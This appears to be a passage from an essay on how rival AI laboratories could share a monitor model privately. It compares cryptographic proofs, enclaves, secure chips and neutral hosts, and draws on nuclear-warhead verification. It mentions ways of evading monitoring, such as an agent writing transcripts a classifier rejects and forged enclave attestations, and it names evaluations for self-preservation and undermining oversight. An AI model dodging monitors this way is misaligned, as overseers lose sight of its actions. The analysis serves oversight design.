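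The comparison also makes the new method look better than it is, because zkLLM is inefficient on short inputs. On the 2,048-token run described earlier, zkLLM took about 30 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. SIGMA took about 25 on its short input, and FlashProve took 0.56 on a newer chip. The extra checking does add little overhead for anyone who already uses multi-party computation, but proofs have since become much faster than the private computation the new method relies on.

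For a lent monitor, the method checks whether the rival ran the agreed model, which is the borrower's concern rather than the owner's. It also undermines the output limit, because the borrower would receive the final internal values for every token instead of a one-bit verdict. For Llama-2-7B and a 10,000-token transcript, that is about 41 million numbers. An owner worried about imitation would refuse unless a third party did the checking.

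### A proof with two provers

The two laboratories could also make a zero-knowledge proof together. They would hold the witness in shares and run the prover's calculations on those shares, producing a valid proof without either seeing the other's part of the witness. Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh showed in 2022 that, over a fast network, this took about twice as long as proving with a single prover, even when the protocol protected against cheating by all but one of the provers. Their tests used circuits far smaller than a language model.

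Doubling FlashProve's time would raise the example borrower's requirement from about 1,000 chips to about 2,000. Computing the witness before the proof would take even more chips. The witness includes every intermediate value in the model, and neither side may see those values, so the laboratories would have to run the model on shares. At SIGMA's measured speed, and if the time grew in proportion to the length, each laboratory would need about 20,000 chips for a model of only 7 billion parameters.

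It is also unclear whom the joint proof would convince. If the protocol for the shared run resists cheating, both laboratories already know that the result is right. A proof would mainly be useful for convincing somebody else, such as a regulator or a court.

### Enclaves and the systems that use them

An enclave holds both secrets in one place and relies on the chip to keep people out. A lent monitor could run in one as follows:

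1. Both laboratories inspect the program that will run the model, and each computes its hash.
2. The enclave starts the program and issues an attestation with that hash and a new public key.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The owner then encrypts the weights with the key, and the borrower does the same with its transcripts.
4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the model and sends out the verdict.

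*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, favours this approach over zero-knowledge proofs for checks between states. It notes that recent chips, including the H100, already support the approach. It considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale, but it was written before the recent gains in proving speed.

Enclaves need very little extra computing. Researchers at Phala Network, which sells such services, reported in 2024 that the H100's protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models by almost nothing. The estimates for the example borrower are only roughly comparable, because they use different models and chips, and those for the two encrypted methods are scaled up from very short inputs.

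| Method | Model in the test (parameters) | Chips for 10 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | About 15 |
| Enclave, at 7% overhead | Same, by assumption | About 16 |
| Zero-knowledge proof by one prover | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | A little over 1,000 |
| Multi-party computation | 7 billion | About 20,000 for each party |
| Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | About 330,000 |

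A frontier model needs several chips working together, and the data passing between them needs protection too. Harack and colleagues wrote that most AI hardware did not yet encrypt its fastest connections, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation was changing this.

Apple has used related technology on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running published software can read it. Apple says those servers delete the data after answering and prevent its staff from seeing it. Outside researchers can inspect the software, but users still have to trust the hardware, because Apple designs the chips and runs the data centres. A borrower would be in the same position if its rival ran the enclave. Apple's system also protects only the person making the request, and does not have to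 show that the request was for a permitted purpose.

In 2025, Google described a system that comes closer to what an owner wants to know. It lets Google learn how people use AI features without reading their data, and Google has applied it to the Recorder app on Pixel phones. The phones upload encrypted transcripts, which only approved programs inside enclaves can decrypt. A language model there sorts the transcripts into categories, and Google's analysts see only totals with differential-privacy noise. An owner could use the same method to learn that roughly 2% of a borrower's exchanges looked like debugging, but the noise would hide a few dozen forbidden questions. Google runs the machines, and users must trust the chip makers and the published programs.

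Researchers have also tried enclaves for AI audits. In 2025, a group at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that runs a safety benchmark on a model inside an enclave and issues a signed result containing the score and the hash of the tested model. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the cloud company whose enclaves the prototype used. The group tested it on fairly small open models, and an audit that runs once is easier to protect than a monitor that runs all day.

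### Broken attestations

In 2025 several academic groups defeated the protections of current Intel and AMD enclaves. With physical access to a server, they could read data that the enclave should have hidden. Some could also produce attestations that passed the usual checks even though the protection was gone. One group showed that the problem extended to Nvidia's protected mode, which relies on the main processor's enclave. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand attacks that require physical access. They named physical security as the defence and announced no fixes for the chips already in use.

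An enclave's vulnerability to physical attack may be acceptable to cloud customers, since few criminals can get into a large data centre. In cross-laboratory monitoring, however, the most likely attacker may own the building that houses the machine. If the enclave were at the borrower's site, the borrower could try to extract the owner's weights, or forge an attestation to hide a program that ignored the permitted-use rule. Moving it to the owner's site would put the transcripts at risk instead. The machine should therefore be somewhere that neither laboratory controls.

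Proofs could limit the damage if someone breaks into the enclave. The program inside holds both the weights and the transcripts, so it can act as an ordinary single prover and could prove a random sample of its verdicts. An intruder could still steal the secrets, but could not produce a valid proof of a false verdict.

### Chips that guard themselves

Some engineers want to build hardware that stays secure in a building controlled by an adversary. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes adding a *guarantee processor* to AI chips. This small processor, the main part of the FlexHEG design mentioned earlier, would sit on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip. There it could check claims about the chip's work without relying on the rest of the machine, and block work that breaks a rule. A sealed case around both would detect tampering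 and respond by erasing any secrets and disabling the chip.

With such hardware, an owner could send encrypted weights to the borrower's data centre. The guarantee processor would decrypt them only for runs that used the agreed prompt and returned one bit, and it would count those runs. The transcripts would never leave the borrower's building, whereas using a neutral host or the owner's server would require sending them out.

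The design includes secure updates so that engineers can repair faults and change the rules. Whoever controls the updates could also remove the rules, so both laboratories would need to approve every update. They would also have to trust the factory. Harack and colleagues doubt that rivals could verify an advanced chip together, because the companies that design and make such chips guard their methods. They see more promise in separate, simpler devices that both sides could inspect, placed around ordinary AI chips.

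Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could produce a working prototype, which industry would then have to develop into a product. Even if that succeeded, new chips would take years to replace the ones in use, so two laboratories that want to start monitoring each other soon cannot rely on this approach.

### Blocking forbidden uses in advance

In most of the methods so far, the borrower uses the model and afterwards proves that it kept to the rules. A neutral host can instead apply many of the rules before the model runs. Its program would accept only signed transcripts of a permitted length and reject duplicates. It would add the agreed prompt itself, run the model, release one bit and delete everything else. The owner would receive a count of the runs and an attestation of the program.

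The borrower then sees neither the weights nor the model's internal values. If a transcript breaks a rule, the host rejects only that transcript, not the whole day's log. The host can also return verdicts within seconds, which homomorphic encryption cannot do for transcripts of this length.

A rejected transcript still leaves a gap in the monitoring. If the host's program includes a classifier that wrongly rejects 1% of honest transcripts, the borrower gets no verdict on 10,000 transcripts a day. The borrower would have to pause those agents or fall back on its own monitor. An agent that wanted to avoid the outside monitor might learn to write transcripts that the classifier rejects, so the borrower should treat a rejection as a reason to look more closely.

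For disputed cases, Harack and colleagues suggest letting people examine sensitive material inside a neutral data centre and send out one bit per judgement. Reviewers' memories cannot be wiped, so they might have to accept limits on where they work next. One of the milder options in the report is a ban on joining any leading AI company for some years. This approach might suit a few cases a month but is unlikely to suit thousands a day.

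Longer outputs could go through a further check. Harack and colleagues describe encrypting data with two keys, one from each side, so that neither can read it alone. The host could keep a written explanation encrypted this way until a second program confirmed that it contained no code or research advice. The owner would then release its key to the borrower. But an owner could withhold the key to put pressure on a rival, so the contract should set a deadline for releasing it and say who decides if the owner refuses.

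Deletion protects the borrower but leaves less to examine if the owner later suspects misuse. If the host kept a commitment to each transcript and the borrower kept the transcript itself, the owner could still ask for a later check with a better classifier. No cryptographic proof can show that the host kept no secret copy, so the laboratories would have to rely on diskless machines, regular memory wipes and control over what leaves the building.

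A neutral host gives better evidence that the one-bit limit and the cap on flags apply to every run, but it cannot catch a research question hidden inside a genuine transcript or control what the borrower does with the verdicts.

The two sides still need a host that both trust. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the chips and the experience, but all three develop AI models themselves and have invested in leading laboratories. Harack and colleagues imagine a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides inspect the hardware, watch the building and must agree before anything goes in or out. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines if the arrangement collapsed. The researchers think construction could start at once, but say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. A site with 16 chips would be much easier to inspect than the large facilities they have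 in mind, but it would still attract very capable thieves because it would hold a frontier model's weights and a rival's research records.

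## Precedents for checking a rival without learning its secrets

The United States and Russia would face a similar problem if they agreed to limit nuclear warheads. Their past treaties relied on counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the weapons. A limit on warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, without learning its design. Physicists have worked on this since the late 1980s, and one of their solutions is a zero-knowledge proof that uses neutrons.

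### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An inspector can check a warhead by its *attributes*, such as whether it contains more than a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare it with a *template*, a warhead already known to be genuine. The template might come from a deployed missile that the inspectors picked. Glaser, Barak and Goldston chose templates in their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that once both sides have agreed on the thresholds for attributes, the host country knows exactly which frauds will pass. A borrower that knows the permitted-use rule is in the same position.

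They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs to examine and finds that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot work out that number because he never saw how many marbles were already in those buckets.

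In 2014 the same researchers published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which included calculations for a physical version. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a bank of detectors, and dense parts block more of the beam. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way, and 500 behind one part of a genuine warhead. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts. A genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200. If someone has removed plutonium and 600 neutrons get through, the total is 1,300.

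For a genuine warhead, every detector shows a total of about 1,200. The inspector knew that number in advance, so she learns nothing about the design from it. She also learns nothing from the random variation around 1,200, which is the same however the total is split between preload and beam.

A dishonest host could present a fake warhead with a matching false preload. To prevent this, the host prepares a preload for every item, including the template, and the inspector randomly assigns the preloads to the items. With one fake among ten items, the false preload has a one-in-ten chance of being paired with the fake. If the detectors also miss a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Three rounds with new preloads cut this to under 1%. The borrower's commitment works the same way, since the borrower makes it before the owner picks a sample.

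### Cubes of aluminium and steel

Researchers built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and published the results in 2016. The test objects were patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a cover, with no nuclear material. The detectors were seven tubes of gel. Neutrons turned tiny droplets in the gel into visible bubbles, so the detectors contained no electronics that either side could tamper with.

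The team tested one pattern that matched the template and four that did not, ten times each. The matching pattern's totals differed from the expected 1,191 bubbles only by chance. Three of the altered patterns gave results that a genuine item would produce less than once in a trillion tests. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to distinguish, since a genuine item would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used one row of detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy, so it demonstrated the principle but did not show that the method would catch a skilled fraud with a real warhead.

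It also showed a weakness that digital proofs mostly avoid. When an item doesn't match, the totals reveal where it differs from the template. A host that prepared its preloads badly could therefore expose part of a genuine design.

A group at MIT proposed another method in a 2016 paper. The host puts a foil in front of the detector. The foil contains the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts the inspector does not know, so the inspector measures only the warhead and foil together. According to MIT News, the 2016 paper relied on a simulated Soviet warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reported physical tests, in which the method distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes in realistic measurement times.

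This kind of masking still reveals an upper limit on the object's mass. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, which describes a related experiment, notes that inspectors can infer the combined mass of the object and the mask. One or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the mask would make the limit too loose to be useful. A borrower that pads its log with blank entries gets the same kind of protection.

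### Thirty years of sealed boxes

Most earlier work used an *information barrier*, an electronic device that measures the warhead, keeps the data inside and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host must be sure that the device does not leak data, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that after thirty years of research no device had satisfied both sides. An inspector may want to take the device apart after the inspection, but the host has most reason to keep it then, because it has held data about the warhead.

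The devices were also too complicated. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. The United Kingdom and Norway tried to solve the trust problem by building a device together from standard parts. Their *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory, after tests on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland. It was still unclear how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

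Kütt and Glaser built a prototype warhead inspection device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped every one of them. Nobody making the chip in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for a future warhead inspection. The prototype compared radiation from small laboratory sources and detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

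A 1970s processor can't run a frontier model, so a laboratory that shares Kütt and Glaser's distrust of modern chips has few alternatives to them. For this reason, designs for data centres already have each side's processor check the other's. But some parts of a monitoring scheme could be almost as simple as Kütt and Glaser's prototype, such as the device that compares the two sides' answers and releases one bit.

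### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Once inspectors have confirmed that a warhead is genuine, they can seal its container, follow it to the dismantlement plant and subtract one from the total. The neutron protocol relies on such custody arrangements, and it doesn't show that the host has declared every warhead. An AI model is easier to duplicate secretly than a warhead, which requires plutonium and a hiding place. The borrower could copy a 400-gigabyte model onto a disk while the owner's inspectors watched the original.

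It's also much easier to define what a warhead is than what a query is for. Warheads of the same type contain the same materials in the same arrangement, and the two sides can agree on how large a difference matters. There is no template for a monitoring query, because the same transcript can serve monitoring one day and debugging the next. The warhead work is a good precedent for showing that the lent model is the right one, which cryptography already does well, but it offers little help in showing what the model is used for.

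Even for warheads, nobody proposes relying on zero-knowledge methods alone. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) observes that these methods often need specialised hardware and make limited, one-time measurements. It proposes using cryptographic records to track warheads between inspections, alongside other verification methods. The owner of an AI model lent for monitoring would also need to check its use continuously, because the borrower runs it all day.

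### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The closest precedent among AI laboratories is from early summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for flattering the user, whistleblowing, self-preservation, helping people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

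Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic handed over model weights. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI reached Claude through its public developer interface. The companies disabled some safeguards outside the models to keep them from interfering with the tests. Both found that the reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted attempts to get around their restrictions, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

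The exercise showed that two rivals could agree on limited access and publish uncomfortable results about each other. It was much less demanding than cross-laboratory monitoring because the models were already on sale and the prompts were test questions, which are far less sensitive than a research team's daily work. Each company also had to reveal some of its tests, because its rival ran the model being tested and received the prompts. Neither company published a proof of which weights had produced the answers or of what the tester later did with those answers. They relied on trust and contracts for both, and Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over a suspected breach of contract a few weeks before the findings came out.

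### What developers and evaluators hide from each other

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty in a milder form. The formal definition in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* adds to each party's private set P a second set, R, of things it needs to learn from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when

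P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. For a lent monitor, the owner needs evidence about purpose that lies in the borrower's transcripts. The borrower needs to inspect a permitted-use rule that the owner may prefer to keep secret.

According to the paper, developers may hide their models' weights, architecture, training methods and data, and details of their safeguards, while evaluators may want to see nearly all of these. Evaluators hide their test questions so that developers can't train on them. This is one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully secret questions.

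Some of these conflicts have easy solutions. A developer might show evaluators one version of a model and sell another, yet not want to say how the versions differ. The paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary label that identifies it and reveals nothing else. A commitment to the weights would be better, because the developer could not later attach it to a different model.

Conflicts over deeper access are harder to settle. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven security risks of giving evaluators access, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test ends. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and came from a project that Google supported. They argue that developers restrict access, and evaluators lack the information they need, because nobody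 has mapped these risks well. Technical methods that hide both the model and the tests, such as the enclave-based audits described earlier, could help, but *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many of the approaches its participants discussed are not yet ready to deploy at scale.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared the arrangement to American bank supervision, in which government supervisors work inside the largest banks.

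In mid-September both commitments were still pledges. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until the companies settled the details and made them public, such auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Other critics asked how evaluators could be independent while working inside the company they were judging, and who would write their standards. METR's October assessment of Anthropic may or may not count as a first result of the pledge, but it gives some idea of what inside access can produce, even though most of its strongest evidence was redacted from the published version.

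An owner and a borrower would want a similar arrangement. Someone both sides accept would work inside the borrower's laboratory, see everything relevant, and tell the owner only whether the borrower had kept the agreement.

Such an evaluator could check things that a proof about the log can't cover. She could ask an engineer why a transcript went to the monitor after a training run failed, look at what happens to the verdicts, or notice an invoice for an undeclared server. If the borrower asked the model a few dozen questions a year about its largest decisions, sampled proofs would probably miss them, but an evaluator who attends the meetings where people make those decisions has a better chance of hearing where the advice came from.

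People are poor at checking large numbers of records, which proofs do well. At ten minutes a transcript, five evaluators could read 240 a day, or about one in 4,200 of the example borrower's daily total. The borrower would have to make about 12,500 forbidden uses before the evaluators had a 95% chance of reading even one, and they might not recognise it. A single chip can prove four times as many entries a day, and neither fatigue nor a plausible excuse would affect the result.

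The evaluator also learns far more than a proof needs to reveal. A proof can be designed to release one bit, but a person who has spent six months in a laboratory knows which experiments failed and what the next model will look like, and she may later work for a competitor. The laboratory can restrict what she sees, but a British-Norwegian exercise in 2010 showed that such restrictions can go badly wrong. Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear site that stood in for a warhead store. The hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made.

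Norway and the United Kingdom report that the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site. They could not identify routes for diverting material or judge whether their seals and detectors would work. Fire and explosives rules restricted them further. This was a friendly exercise between allies, so two competing laboratories should expect more difficulty unless they define their terms and agree beforehand on what the evaluator may see. The report recommends several visits and long discussions before any real inspection.

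### When more assurance exposes more

An essay in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, goes further, claiming that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

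The essay builds on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work share a building. A missile silo is easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres present the same difficulty, and a lent monitor is an extreme case because the same chips run the same model for both permitted and forbidden work.

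This gets worse over time because a rival can store even compliance reports as narrow as the daily transcript counts and study them later with better AI. Any remaining uncertainty also gives critics on the other side a reason to demand more access.

This is a serious objection to data-centre taps and embedded evaluators, because checking more nearly always exposes more. It is weaker against a zero-knowledge proof of fixed size on a fixed schedule. Proving all of the log instead of 1% would take the borrower much more computing but tell the owner almost nothing extra about the borrower's research. The trade-off returns when the owner asks whether the log is complete. The essay proposes letting the inspected party verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed, but accepts that nobody knows whether this would work for AI chips against a hostile state.

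### Agreements between competitors

Two laboratories that trust each other's evidence could still face problems under competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the motive. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

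The firm warns that a pact among laboratories to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, only partly protect such a pact. Amodei has suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few companies with aligned commercial interests should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver. Embedded evaluators avoid the issue because each company can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals.

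Lending a monitor requires an agreement between rivals, but a fairly narrow one. The owner limits what the borrower may do with the owner's model, and the borrower can still automate its research with its own model. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to such an agreement, though a promise by both laboratories not to automate research at all would look much more like a pact to restrict output.

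The evidence that rivals exchange could also create legal risk. If two companies regularly told each other how many agents they run, they could more easily match each other's pace, and antitrust authorities are wary of competitors who share sensitive business data. A laboratory's lawyers may therefore have their own reasons to prefer a proof that reveals only a yes or no answer.
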